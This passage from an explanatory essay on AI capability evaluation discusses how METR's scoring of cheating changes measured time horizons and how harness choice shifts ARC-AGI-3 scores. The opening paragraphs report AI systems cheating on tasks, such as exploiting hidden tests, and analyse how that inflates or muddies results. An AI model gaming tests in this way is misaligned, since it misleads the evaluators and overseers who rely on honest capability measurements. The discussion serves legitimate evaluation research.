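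The three rules correspond to different assumptions about how the system would have done if it had been unable to cheat. Counting cheating as failure assumes it would have failed every time, which may be too harsh because a system can cheat on a task it could have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success assumes it would always have succeeded. Discarding the attempts assumes it would have done as well as in its honest attempts at similar tasks, which is too generous if it mostly cheats when it is stuck. If METR had caught every case of cheating, counting cheating as failure would give a lower limit on the honest time horizon and counting it as success would give an upper limit, apart from sampling error. Any cheating METR missed makes even the lower figure too high.

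METR's usual rule is still reasonable for deciding whether a system did what the task asked. But it makes the result depend on the system's willingness to cheat as well as its capability. A developer could raise its model's time horizon by training it to follow the rules, without making it better at programming. METR believes that the wording of the instructions can also change how often a model cheats.

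METR used other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but also says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR has since revised its tests. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The revision adds much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which should reduce the need to extrapolate. It also adds more open-ended tasks. In one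 of these, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful. Such tasks have no hidden tests for a system to exploit, but they again require human graders, so the problem of grader severity returns.

Newsroom America also reports that the original time horizons doubled every four months. At that rate, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about 18 months, so the choice of rule for scoring cheating could by itself shift GPT-5.6 Sol's position on the trend line by that much.

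### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

The test harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes on the questions, carries out the model's actions and determines how much the model can remember from one step to the next. Changing the harness therefore changes the model's attempts, whereas evaluators who disagree about cheating are scoring the same attempts.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. A system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores well if it needs few actions compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and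 summarises long conversations so that they fit in its memory.

These two scores also come from different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts. The full results separate the two influences.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
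| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scores 36 points higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness at maximum effort, and 80 points higher at low effort. Effort hardly affects the score with the Provider Adapter, and Astra's lowest score with it is 34 points above its highest with the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper, at about $17,000 instead of $26,000 at maximum effort, because the model didn't have to work out the same things repeatedly.

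Before Astra came out, OpenAI criticized the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra show an effect in the same direction.

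The disagreement over Astra's two scores is about whether a score should describe the model alone or the model together with the software around it. Neither score is a grading error. Careful human checkers watching recordings of the games would count the same actions and arrive at the same two numbers, so a calibration set can't correct one score to match the other.

OpenAI argues for testing with the settings used in its own products, ChatGPT and Codex. This is persuasive for someone deciding whether to use one of those products, because the customer gets the model and its memory system together. The harness is therefore part of the system being tested, and a test without it would underestimate what the product can do.

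The argument is weaker for comparing models from different developers. If each model has its own harness, one may lead because its harness stores old reasoning better, not because the model is better. ARC Prize designed the Standard harness to give every model the same minimal interface, and it believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. On that view, the harness is part of the test. But a shared harness doesn't necessarily suit every model equally. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning than a model that has learned to write good notes. This resembles a grader that favours some systems, except that no trusted panel exists to decide which harness is neutral.

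Other evaluators treat the harness differently. METR chooses a harness to suit each new model after trying the model on a small set of practice tasks before the main test. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own programs. Astra built maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people in its human tests had no such tools.

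Whichever definition evaluators choose, they have to use it for every system in a comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces the source of a widely repeated claim, which TNW itself had published, that Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol only 7.8%. Astra's figure came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard one. With the Standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, so 37 points of the apparent 92-point lead came from changing the harness. ARC Prize now plans to publish clearly labelled results from both harnesses.
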